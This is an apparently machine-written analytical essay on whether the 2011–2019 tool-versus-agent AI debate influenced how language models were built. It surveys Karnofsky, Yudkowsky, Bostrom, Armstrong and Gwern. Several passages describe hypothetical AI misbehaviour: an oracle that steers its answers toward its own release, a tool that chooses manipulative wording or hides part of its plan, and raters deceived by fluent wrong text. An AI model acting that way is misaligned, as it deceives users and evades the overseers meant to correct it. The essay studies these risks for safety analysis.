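# Did the debate over tool AI and agent AI shape how language models were built?

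## What the question asks and what would count as influence

Tool AI and agent AI are two ideas about how an advanced artificial intelligence might work. A tool AI works out information or plans and displays them, leaving every action to a person. An agent AI chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out. Since 2011, people worried about advanced AI have argued over whether anyone could build a powerful AI that stayed a tool, and whether it would be safer.

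Both sides made forecasts. In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of general AI. A forum user reposted the critique as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, and commenters replied that agents were faster and more capable, so people would hand decisions over to them. "Tools won't remain mere tools for long," one wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that most software already acts without asking anyone.

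Ten years later, Karnofsky's picture of AI seemed right. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answered questions in a text box, and Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) described the AI applications of that period as tools. By 2026, developments seemed to favor the other side of the debate. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes systems that run code, browse the web and work through a task in a loop without a person guiding each step.

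Participants in an April 2023 forum thread, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), gave different answers. One thought development was clearly heading towards agents. Another thought both camps had been fairly wrong, because the new systems were far more general than the tool camp had expected and yet were hardly agents. A third thought the distinction was confused. The participant who expected agents said they would admit being wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still little more than autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without a human, provided this wasn't because people had coordinated to slow agents down.

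The systems of 2026 take long series of actions, so that forecast has held up well. The condition about coordination is more interesting, since a forecast can come true because the trend was strong, or fail because people heeded the warning. The accuracy of the forecasts therefore doesn't show whether the debate changed anything. A developer might have released a chat assistant out of caution, or because a chat assistant was the best product it could make that year.

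### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers feed it a very large body of writing and adjust it until its predictions are good. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If it receives "Is there a train to Edinburgh on Friday morning?", it may produce a reply, or the next line of a novel in which a character asks the question. Developers make an assistant by training the base model further to answer questions and follow requests in conversation.

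Part of that further training is usually reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. No rule scores the helpfulness of an answer the way the rules of chess score a game, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions become the score.

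An assistant on its own only produces text. A scaffold is ordinary software that calls a language model repeatedly and carries out the actions it writes. For example, when the model writes a request for a web search, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished. Van Duijn and colleagues call this software a harness and define an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. A developer can add a harness without changing anything inside the network.

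The older debate also used the term oracle AI, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom defined in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) as an AI whose only permitted action is answering questions. A related idea is boxing, which means limiting an AI's channels to the outside world, for example by denying it internet access. Armstrong and O'Rorke observed in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that even a perfect box leaves one channel open, because people read the answers and act on them. An oracle and a tool could look identical on a screen, but an oracle may be a confined system with goals of its own, while a tool, as Karnofsky meant it, has no goals.

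### One train journey, booked twice

Suppose a traveller types: "Get me to Edinburgh by noon on Friday for under £60."

A tool searches the timetable and the fares, scores the possible journeys and shows the best three, with a note that the cheapest allows only six minutes to change trains. The traveller picks one, opens the rail company's website and pays. If the traveller closes the window instead, no ticket is booked.

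Given the same sentence, an agent signs in to the traveller's account, finds that the cheapest fare has sold out, tries splitting the journey at York, pays with a stored card and forwards the ticket. If the payment page rejects the card, the agent tries another. Kolt gives a larger example, in which an agent with the goal of arranging an overseas holiday breaks the goal into parts, makes a plan and carries it out.

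Both systems first work out which journey best fits the request. The tool then displays the result, while the agent books it, and this is the distinction Karnofsky drew. The traveller has a chance to catch a tool's mistake on the screen, but may not notice an agent's mistake until it appears on a bank statement. But the agent saves the traveller time, and it can deal with a fare that turns out to be sold out.

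Some cases fall in between. An agent might do everything described above but wait for the traveller's approval before paying. The traveller still makes the final decision, but sees only the journey the software selected. How much that approval matters depends on how much the traveller can check.

### Three meanings of "agent"

The train example makes the distinction look clearer than it is, because "agent" is used for very different systems. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) compares two papers from the same AI conference, both with "agent" in the title. One linked several language models to make medical decisions, and the other used reinforcement learning to train systems for open-ended tasks such as hide and seek. Bent also quotes a complaint from a 1999 textbook that the term had no universally accepted definition.

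Whether a chatbot like ChatGPT counts as an agent depends on the definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven influential ones. The earliest, from 1995, counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. Bent proposes stricter minimum requirements, which basic chatbots don't meet. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer to grade systems by degree, and they give the ChatGPT of 2022 "partial" autonomy.

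Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what the word describes, and it can describe at least three things.

"Agent" can describe how a system was trained. In reinforcement learning, it is the name for the learner. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, is an agent in this sense, though it could affect only the stones on a board. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accordingly rank AlphaGo above ChatGPT for autonomy but below ChatGPT for impact on the world. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also link agency to training in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out a plan for AI without agency. They hold that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text has no goals, and that RLHF and training on instructions typically give it some.

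The word can also describe what a system is connected to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that an AI that recommends share trades and one that executes them may contain the same model and differ in the tools and permissions around it. Their example of a better-connected system is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, with control of a web browser. They rate it above ChatGPT on both autonomy and impact. A developer can add or remove such a connection without retraining the model.

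Finally, it can describe how a system behaves, whatever its training and connections. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency as observable steering towards an outcome in spite of obstacles, and gives the example of a chess program that moves towards checkmate however its opponent plays. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer a sharper criterion, which is roughly that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. If the rail company changed its website so that the "reserve" button cancelled the booking, an agent by this criterion would book some other way, while a recorded sequence of clicks would go on pressing the button.

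The other two do not fully determine behaviour. Bengio and colleagues note that even a base model can act as a goal-directed system if a scaffold includes the goal in its prompt at every turn, because the model then writes what a person with that goal would probably write. A model with extensive reinforcement learning and full web access might still give up at the first error page.

A company that trains a model heavily by reinforcement learning but withholds web access has moved toward building agents in one sense of "agent" and held back in another. Later sections therefore treat the three senses separately.

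### Four tests of influence

Any claim that safety arguments shaped these products has to be weighed against the simpler explanation that companies built what would sell. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the laboratories are making AI agentic because this makes business sense and their users want it. Commercial motives could also explain why the products of 2022 were not agents. If models were too unreliable to act, a chat window may have been the only thing worth selling.

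Four tests help tell influence from coincidence. Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, each release an assistant that cannot open web pages.

The first test is whether developers stated their reason for a design choice at the time. A hypothetical company, Alder, would pass if its designers wrote a memo before the release saying they left out web access because a model that acts online would be hard to correct. Another, Birch, would fail if its chief executive gave the same reason in an interview three years later, when caution had become good publicity, and no earlier document mentioned it. Even at the time, a reason is easy to state, so this test is not enough on its own.

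Influence also requires a traceable route from the debate to the designers. Alder's memo cites its writer's own published work on oracle AI. Birch's engineers have never come across the argument; they dropped the web feature after it crashed in a demonstration. The route can be hiring, funding or conversation as well as citation. But nearly everybody in a small field has read the same essays, so having read them is weak evidence of influence.

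The third test, a choice that performance and cost do not explain, is the hardest to meet. Alder's trials show that web access would make answers much more accurate at almost no expense, but the company leaves it out and loses customers. Birch also leaves it out, but in its trials web access makes every answer slower and many of them worse, so any sensible firm would have done the same. Real cases will seldom be this clear, because companies rarely publish such trials and a feature can be both dangerous and unprofitable, as when an assistant buys the wrong ticket.

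The last test is a comparison with developers outside the debate. In the year when Alder declines to connect its assistant to the web, several firms with similar technology and no ties to AI safety circles ship that feature. But Birch's competitors all leave it out, regardless of what they have read. The comparison is weaker if the outsiders have more money or different customers, or if they are copying the insiders.

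A choice that passed all four tests would be hard to attribute to anything but the debate. One that passed only the first two would show that people at the company believed the argument, but not that their belief changed the product. A failed test may only mean that the relevant documents have not been made public.

### Restraint, methods and discouragement

Influence could have travelled by more than one route, and the tests apply a little differently to each.

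Alder's decision is a case of restraint, in which somebody did not build something or built it later than they could have, even if only by a year. Restraint is hard to identify because an absent feature leaves little evidence, and its absence may need no explanation.

A second possibility is that people in the debate invented methods which developers then used. Suppose a researcher who wants AI to answer rather than act finds a way to train a model to admit when it is unsure, and a company adopts the technique because customers trust the result. The adoption fails the third test because performance explains it completely. The debate may still have led to the invention, but judging that requires asking why the researcher was working on the problem and how soon somebody else would have solved it. A method also may not serve its inventor's purpose, since a model that follows instructions reliably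 is better both as a tool and as an agent.

The debate could also have discouraged restraint, since holding back would have seemed pointless if enough people believed that tools inevitably become agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would beat tools commercially and in intelligence, which would make reliance on tools highly unstable. The LessWrong post *AGI isn't just a technology* cites that essay to support the view that humanity is unlikely to stop short of fully agentic AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that, since people will make agents anyway, it might be best to speed up work on agents and slow down work on tool-like planners, so that agents arrive before there is a large stock of planning ability for them to use.

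These posts show that the inference circulated on the forums where the debate took place, but not that any developer acted on it. Better evidence would be a record of a company considering restraint and then dropping the idea because others would build agents anyway. Even that record would have to be read with caution, since a company that hoped to sell agents had a commercial reason to find the argument convincing.

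## 2011–2014: the case for tool AI and oracle AI, and the first replies

The argument for tool AI came out of a decision about charitable giving. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a charity that believed a future AI would probably wipe out humanity unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed his doubts by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, and they kept arguing by email until late June. They then published the whole exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

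Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, was also on the call. He said the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to whatever people eventually built, but he didn't discuss tool AI.

### A program that only reports

On the call, Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the consequences of different actions couldn't simply report them. Tallinn answered that the calculation could be dangerous, since a powerful AI might turn the planet into computing hardware to reach or check an answer. He thought side effects would be especially hard to rule out in a system that could rewrite its own code.

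Karnofsky didn't see why the system would need to rewrite anything. He pointed out that computers overtook people at arithmetic almost overnight by running procedures people already understood. If people came to understand prediction equally well, they could program that too. His first sketch had two lines, one to predict what would follow from a hypothetical action and one to print the prediction.

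Tallinn admitted that he hadn't considered this possibility, but he soon found a weakness in it. Anybody could attach a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried the predictor for the best action and carried out each answer. His example program queried it for the data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. The combination would have a goal even though the predictor had none. The scaffolds that later turned language models into agents have the same structure.

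On 18 May Karnofsky sent a fuller version, which he nicknamed the Google Maps AGI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's.) With shorter names for its parts, it looks like this:

```
1  usefulness = interpret(request)
2  for each action in possible_actions:
3      outcome = predict(action, data)
4      score = usefulness(outcome)
5      if score is the best so far, keep this action
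6  report(best action)
```

Suppose a patient types: "Find the cheapest way to cure my disease."

Line 1 turns the request into a way of scoring outcomes, which gives high scores to those where the patient is well and has spent little. Karnofsky assumed the program would understand the request about as well as a person would. Line 2 goes through a fixed list of possible actions, such as taking an existing drug for six weeks or manufacturing a new protein.

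Line 3, the difficult step, predicts what each action would lead to. It uses a fixed body of data too large for anyone to read, which in this example might include trial results and genetic records. Karnofsky imagined this step predicting about as well as a human, but on far better hardware. Lines 4 and 5 score each predicted outcome and keep the best action found so far.

Line 6 displays the winner. Karnofsky wanted something like a route map, which would break the treatment into steps and show the predicted results at different times and under different assumptions. The patient could add a condition, such as no surgery, and run the program again.

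Written as a formula, the first five lines find the action *a* that maximizes *U(P(a, D))*, where *D* is the data, *P* the prediction and *U* the usefulness score. An agent could do the same calculation, but its last line would read "execute" instead of "report", so the agent would order the protein and book the injection.

Karnofsky thought only the prediction function needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers, and he asked Tallinn which part of the program worried him. Tallinn chose the prediction function. They had defined the program as a general AI, so all of its general intelligence had to be somewhere, and he said the function had become "a rug" with every potential problem swept under it. Karnofsky replied that people imagine the consequences of an action without performing it, and he saw no reason why applying a formula to digital data should interfere with the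 world.

Tallinn also asked whether adding the master program would be trivial, and Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Tallinn then described several groups with rival systems, each under pressure to cut the time its system spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed the pressure would exist but didn't think it mattered much. He thought whoever switched on such a system first could ask it for superweapons and take control of the world without ever letting it act.

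He called a tool enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He claimed that the danger would come from greedy or malicious people, and that research into giving an AI good goals would do nothing to reduce it.

By the end, Karnofsky thought the disagreement was mostly about philosophy and human behaviour, such as how to treat uncertainty and how people would use a given kind of AI, and little about programming. This seems right about the master program, since both men thought somebody could probably write one but disagreed about whether anyone sensible would. It seems less right about the prediction function, where they never settled the technical question.

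### The critique of May 2012

A year later Karnofsky explained publicly, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, why GiveWell would not recommend the charity. Tool AI was the second of three main objections, and it depended partly on the first. In the first, Karnofsky argued that even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked a "Friendly" AI's goals, switching it on would end in disaster more than nine times out of ten, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. A tool would allow testing, because people could examine its predictions and use it to try out any goals they later wanted to give an agent. Karnofsky was recommending tools partly as a safer route to agents.

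His main example was again Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. It isn't designed to make the driver take a particular journey, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose. He argued that other software worked in much the same way, or easily could. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions aloud on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its leading answers and their scores.

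Karnofsky then restated the choice between "report" and "execute" as two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating the best action. The tool then summarizes the result for the user, including the action's likely effects and the main alternatives, while the agent takes the action. Programmers can choose either second step if they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky wrote that most or all modern software allowed this. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence in general works by considering and scoring possible actions before taking any.

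He forecast from these two claims that a tool should be the "default picture" of general AI. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and software was steadily becoming more intelligent, so very intelligent software would probably run as a tool too.

Karnofsky also answered three objections he had heard in conversation. One was that an AI powerful enough to matter would have to improve itself and would become an agent in the process. He replied that developers could run the improvement for a set number of rounds and get a better tool.

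Another was that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He proposed giving it a fixed dataset, or a short list of safe actions such as querying Google, and having it ask for anything further. As checks proved reliable, developers could drop them and allow it more autonomy. This is a sensible way to introduce a new system, but it has no obvious stopping point. A system that starts with web searches and loses its approval steps one at a time could become an agent without anyone deciding to build one.

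The remaining objection was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky accepted this for the sake of argument, but said that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore the institute's safety theories. He thought the right response would be security measures to stop people from launching dangerous agents.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and said that some of Karnofsky's complaints were correct and that the others, including the one about tool AI, hadn't yet received a clear written answer. Amodei also reviewed a draft. Karnofsky noted that his reviewers didn't necessarily agree with him, so Amodei's review shows only that a future head of an AI company knew the argument in 2012.

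### Yudkowsky's reply, tried on the patient's request

Yudkowsky replied in June 2012. He allowed that tool AI might turn out to be the best design, but objected that it sounded simple only because Karnofsky had described it in English. He made several separate arguments, some of which are stronger objections to the six lines of code than others.

He began with the loop in line 2, which tries every possible action. He wrote that even Google Maps doesn't do this. Route planners follow the most promising partial routes and ignore the rest, and the faster methods find a good route without guaranteeing the best. Trying every action would be far harder in the patient's case. There are twenty kinds of amino acid, so a protein only 100 units long could be any of about 10^130 sequences. No computer could try them all, so the program would have to work out which ones to try.

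Yudkowsky compared this to the Rubik's Cube. It took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least twenty moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that could solve any position in twenty. This took new mathematics and new code, which the brain's ordinary planning could never have replaced. A program that found cures nobody else could find would have to do similar original research, so it would be much more than a calculator with a large database. This is a strong objection to lines 2 and 3 as Karnofsky wrote them. It doesn't apply to line 6, since a program could do original research and still only display the result.

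Yudkowsky then listed four abilities that appeared in the code only as function names: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, choosing a plan without trying every option, and explaining the plan. He also doubted that researchers would find one human "predictive algorithm" in the brain that they could run on faster hardware.

An earlier comment on the repost of Karnofsky's argument, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, raised a more precise problem with prediction. The function might predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the program recommends it. In the patient's case, a drug could work perfectly in everyone who takes it and still be a poor recommendation because its description frightens people away. A program that predicts the effects of its recommendations will favour whatever text has the best effect on the reader, so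 it would be influencing the patient even though line 6 still read "report".

Yudkowsky's next argument concerned that last line. Suppose the program recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure the disease. The patient asks why, but no human can confirm that the protein will fold as predicted, so approving the plan means trusting the program. He made the same point with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, where the full reason for a single move is a tree of billions of positions that nobody could read.

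Karnofsky could have partly answered this by pointing to his own emphasis on testing. A doctor doesn't need to understand a protein to try it on cells, then on animals, then on a few volunteers, and much of medicine already works like this. But testing depends on being able to try a plan on a small scale and stop if it goes wrong, so it would help far less with a plan to vaccinate a whole country in a month, or one whose harm appears after twenty years.

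Yudkowsky argued that the obvious remedy, making the program prefer plans that people can understand, creates new problems. He borrowed an example from a commenter that closely matches the patient's request. The program is asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it replies that the patient will certainly die of it soon. The patient believes this and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost, as requested.

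Karnofsky's code as written would not produce this answer, because it scores only treatments and the display just describes the winner. This becomes a problem if the program also scores different ways of describing the treatment, because it can then select wording for its effect. Yudkowsky thought a useful tool would have to do this, since explaining a very complicated plan is a hard problem that no fixed display could solve. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a simple display is enough. It is enough for a train journey, and probably for most existing drugs, but Yudkowsky's doubts are more convincing for a treatment that no human could have invented.

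He also disputed the forecast. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without a person's approval, he wrote. Factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act without it. Developers keep a human in the loop when human advice is worth the trouble of getting it, and he believed it usually isn't. He added that AI researchers were generally more excited by self-driving cars than by better maps.

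Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were partly counting different things. Karnofsky had in mind the applications that people open and use, while Yudkowsky included all the software that runs unnoticed. Both observations are true, and together they suggest that whether a tool or an agent is better depends on the task. A tool would work very well for the patient, who makes one important decision and can spend an hour on it. But a device that adjusts a drug dose every minute has to act by itself to be useful.

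In his last argument, Yudkowsky defended the institute. He said that whether a program reports or acts, it needs a model of the world and has to identify the user inside that model, so both kinds of program require somebody who understands how such mathematics goes wrong. He mentioned that he had tried to describe exactly what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and hadn't got very far.

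In the comments, Karnofsky applied his idea to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning machine. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts using an enormous collection of arbitrary programs, and that nobody could tell what they represented. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't work like a human mind either, yet its developers had built a display that people understand. They had a similar disagreement about the program that combined 107 algorithms to win a competition to predict Netflix users' film ratings. Yudkowsky thought it would be very hard to say why it made a given prediction, and Karnofsky guessed that its designers had good ways of finding out, but neither had checked.

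### The oracle as an agent in a box

In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky had called his program a form of oracle. By 2012 he was distinguishing it from the oracle AI that the institute sometimes discussed, and he complained that the institute had published almost nothing about tools. The main paper on oracles was *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. It notes that a superintelligent system might have flawed goals and great power to pursue them, and that making such a system safe in general had proved harder than expected. It therefore examines ways to control a more limited system, the oracle, and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

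The paper's case for methods of control rests on the assumption that an oracle might need controlling. Karnofsky objected to this assumption. He read the paper as taking for granted that an oracle was an agent "trapped in a box", with motives that his tool would lack.

The two systems could fail the patient in different ways. Karnofsky's tool might misread the request or make a bad prediction, and it would then display a bad treatment without trying to hide the fault. An oracle with goals might choose its answer to serve some further purpose. If it had the goal of being released, for example, it might recommend a treatment that only worked if somebody connected the oracle to a laboratory.

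Boxing is therefore a sensible precaution with an oracle but would add little with a true tool. But a developer first has to know which kind of system it has, and may not be able to tell from the system's answers alone.

Tallinn had doubted whether a clear line existed. He suggested to Karnofsky that an oracle might have a goal that nobody had deliberately given it, such as making its answers as likely as possible to be true. He proposed asking the designer of any supposedly safe oracle what the oracle would do with an extremely hard question, and what exactly would prevent it from doing harm while it looked for the answer. If the question was about an incurable disease, more computers and more experiments on patients would both improve the chance of a correct answer. Karnofsky thought this was a fair question for anyone worried about an oracle, but it didn't trouble him about his own program,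 which used fixed data and then stopped.

Yudkowsky had given a broader version of Tallinn's argument some years earlier. He wrote that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to learn and pick out a good answer from a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed out that ordinary software also picks out good answers. Both could be right if "goal" covers everything from finding the shortest route to wanting to escape, and people in the early debate often used the word that loosely.

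### Bostrom's four types

Bostrom returned to these questions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought them to a much wider public. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), written for an online reading group, summarises his division of advanced AI into "castes". Besides the oracle, these include the genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and the sovereign, which acts independently in pursuit of long-range aims. The remaining caste is the tool, which Bostrom defined as a system not designed to behave in a goal-directed way, according to *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* (2014).

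In the patient's case, an oracle would name a treatment, while a genie would arrange it and then stop. A sovereign with the general aim of improving health might treat the patient without being asked and go on to reorganise the hospital. A tool would run Karnofsky's six lines.

Bostrom didn't separate oracles and tools as sharply as Karnofsky did. He allowed that an oracle could be either a tool without goals or an agent that could act only by answering. He also thought each type could more or less imitate the others. If the patient's family asked an oracle what to do next every morning and always obeyed, the result would be very similar to a sovereign. The types therefore differ mainly in how people try to control them, and Bostrom warned that ranking them by safety was harder than it seemed. Even an oracle that worked perfectly would give great power to the one person who asked the questions.

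A genie or a sovereign might also describe its plan before acting. Grace doubted that this would always help. An AI with a mistaken model of what people value can't identify the details that would upset them, so its summary may leave those details out. For example, a patient might approve a treatment without learning that it causes permanent deafness, because the AI's model gave no importance to hearing.

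She also pointed out that oversight requires someone to be there to give instructions and consent, and that the work could become very slow if that person must understand every decision. She thought closely supervised systems might be unable to compete with more autonomous ones, even when the burden of supervision was small compared with the disaster it was meant to prevent. Gwern's later essay made this argument the centre of its case against tool AI.

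Bostrom had two main worries about tools, as summarised in SuperSummary's study guide. A powerful search could find a dangerous solution, and it could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody had planned. The first is close to Yudkowsky's example of the patient's suicide, in which the result meets the stated criterion in a way that no one intended. The second would arise inside the search. If finding a cure takes years of computation, a good program has to manage its own work and decide which experiments to simulate and where to get more computing power, which is rather like what an agent does.

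Not everyone in the reading group was persuaded. One member said that when he paused a general-purpose problem solver halfway through its search, he could predict its next steps exactly, even though he couldn't predict the final answer. He thought that only opaque searches, such as neural networks, could produce an agent by accident. Another argued that the important feature of a tool is that it does nothing until somebody asks, whatever goals one reads into it. A third had liked the idea of AI without goals until he read the researcher Paul Christiano, who warned that people might try to write a program that pursues no goal and fail. Christiano wrote that most software doesn't have that kind of bug, but that strange things can happen when the program is produced by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

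These comments identified a gap in the whole discussion. A programmer can read and change the separate lines for predicting, scoring and reporting in Karnofsky's code, but a neural network has no such lines. Its developers still control line 6, because they can decide whether to connect the network to anything, but they can't easily check that it does what the earlier lines describe.

### What each side committed itself to

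In June 2011 Tallinn tried to quantify his disagreement with Karnofsky. As he understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that the first general AI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AI. Tallinn gave this combination less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said that Tallinn's description of his view wasn't exactly right but might be close enough.

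However, Karnofsky thought it more likely that specialised AI would make the institute's work obsolete before general AI existed, and he saw a strong possibility that the whole conversation would look silly in fifty years. He and Tallinn agreed more closely about timing. Tallinn put the chance of general AI within two decades, by about 2031, at 10% or more, which Karnofsky didn't find unreasonable.

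Few of their other claims came with dates or probabilities, but most are definite enough for later events to count against them.

| Who | Claim about future systems | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | General AI will by default display its conclusions and leave action to people. | The most capable systems routinely act for their users. |
| Karnofsky | People will connect such a system to the world only when they are very confident that this is safe. | Developers do so while admitting that they can't rule out serious harm. |
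| Karnofsky | General AI will come from people understanding prediction and programming it, because learning by trial and error would need a perfect simulation of the world. | Broad abilities emerge from training that developers don't fully understand. |
| Tallinn | Turning a good predictor into an agent takes only a simple loop. | Developers add the loop to a good predictor, and it still can't complete long tasks. |
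| Tallinn | Developers will use early versions of an AI to help program later ones. | Leading developers keep AI out of their own research. |
| Yudkowsky | Developers will remove human approval wherever it costs more than it adds. | Approval steps survive in competitive products although they slow the work and catch few mistakes. |
| Yudkowsky | People will be unable to check the plans of a very capable tool. | Ordinary users reliably notice bad plans, including ones that no human could have devised. |

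Karnofsky's claim about confidence matters most for judging the debate's influence. He expected developers to hold back from building agents out of ordinary good sense, whether or not they had heard of the Singularity Institute. If he was right, a company that released a tool in 2022 might have been careful without having been influenced by the debate.

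## 2014–2019: the argument that tools become agents, and its critics

Karnofsky expected people to keep a powerful AI disconnected until they were very confident that connecting it was safe. Critics of tool AI now argued that even sensible people would abandon this caution, because an agent would often be the better choice. Others replied that people could have most of the benefits without building anything that pursued open-ended goals of its own.

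### A tool that recommends itself

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on oracles, made the shortest of these arguments in a forum post, *Tools want to become agents*. He argued that a tool has to find the best plan its user can carry out with the available resources, which include the tool itself.

Suppose the manager of a large office building asks a tool AI for the best way to cut the heating bill. New insulation would be expensive, and the caretaker can adjust the valves only twice a day. The program can predict how the building warms and cools, and it could adjust the valves every minute at almost no cost. The best plan is therefore for the manager to let the program control the valves, which turns the tool into an agent. The more capable the program is, the better this plan compares with the others.

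Armstrong thought this would hold for almost any goal. It might not be explicit in the plan, which could create an agent as a side effect or have the manager consult the program so often that the program effectively ran the heating. He added that the tool might be motivated to hide this part of the plan, depending on how people had programmed its preferences. The tool would have that motive only if it cared whether anyone adopted its plan, and Karnofsky's program did not. The main argument doesn't depend on the tool hiding anything, because an honest consultant could give the manager the same advice.

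One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. The reply was that this instruction stops the tool itself but doesn't limit what its plan may contain. Another commenter asked how anyone would prevent people from making a tool more agent-like "because each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This fairly describes Karnofsky's own proposal to remove checks as they proved unnecessary.

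But the manager still makes the decision, and can rule out automatic valves and ask again. Armstrong's argument shows that a good tool will often recommend using an agent. How many people accept that advice depends on what they would lose by refusing it.

### The cost of a person in the loop

Gwern Branwen addressed that drawback in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay from 2016 with later additions. The economic half of his argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If only one step of a process gets faster, the other steps soon take up nearly all the time, and speeding up that step further hardly helps.

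Say the heating program takes 60 minutes to work out the next day's settings, and an engineer takes another 60 to check them. A program ten times faster does its part in 6 minutes, but the engineer still needs 60. The total falls from 120 minutes to 66, so the whole process is only about 1.8 times faster.

| Program's speed | Program | Check | Total | Overall speed-up | Total without the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
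| As now | 60 min | 60 min | 120 min | 1 | 60 min |
| 10 times faster | 6 min | 60 min | 66 min | 1.8 | 6 min |
| 100 times faster | 0.6 min | 60 min | 60.6 min | 1.98 | 0.6 min |

In general, the speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is the program's share of the original time and *s* is how many times faster the program becomes. If *p* is one half, the speed-up always stays below 2. But the speed gained by removing the engineer's check keeps growing as the program gets faster. Removing the check makes the process twice as fast at the start, and 11 times as fast once the program is ten times faster.

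Gwern's example was high-frequency trading, where a firm would be at a crippling disadvantage if a person accounted for half of the delay in its trades. Firms therefore keep people out of the process, and when a program goes wrong, it can lose a great deal of money before anyone works out what is happening.

Gwern also argued that the benefit of having a slow human checker catch mistakes shrinks over time. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern later added a note to the essay saying that the people who rated answers for OpenAI's RLHF were easily fooled by text that was fluent but wrong, or that went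 beyond their own knowledge.

The calculation assumes that no job goes ahead without a full check. If the engineer examined one day's settings in ten, checking would take an average of 6 minutes a day and the faster program would bring the total down to 12 minutes, a tenfold gain with a person still involved. The calculation also leaves out the errors that checking prevents. If an hour of checking per day prevents a serious error on one day in a hundred, it is worthwhile when each error would take more than 100 hours to fix. A check that easily meets this standard in a hospital may not meet it in an office.

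Gwern accepted that laws and the fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thought the economic pressure to adopt them would always remain. If that is right, money alone can explain most moves from tools to agents, and a company that kept a check despite its cost would be unusual enough to be good evidence that the debate had influenced it.

### Learning as a kind of action

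Gwern put more weight on the essay's other argument, that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A learner does better if it can choose what to study and how long to think, and Gwern counted these choices as actions.

The heating records might show that the boiler came on at six every winter weekday for ten years, but they don't show what happens if it comes on at four. A program that can switch it on at four one Sunday will learn more from that morning than from another year of the same records.

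A program that chooses its tests well can need far fewer of them. For example, a program might have to find the point at which a valve opens on a dial with about 1,000 positions. It would need something like 1,000 tests to find the exact point if it tried positions at random, but only about ten if it always tested the middle of the remaining range, because each test halves the range. For simple problems of this kind, Gwern cites the general result that the number of examples needed for an error rate ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

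Gwern found similar choices throughout machine learning. A network can use attention to concentrate on the relevant part of its input and can spend longer on a hard question. A training program can select the most useful examples, and another program can design the network. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and reached positions that had never appeared in human games.

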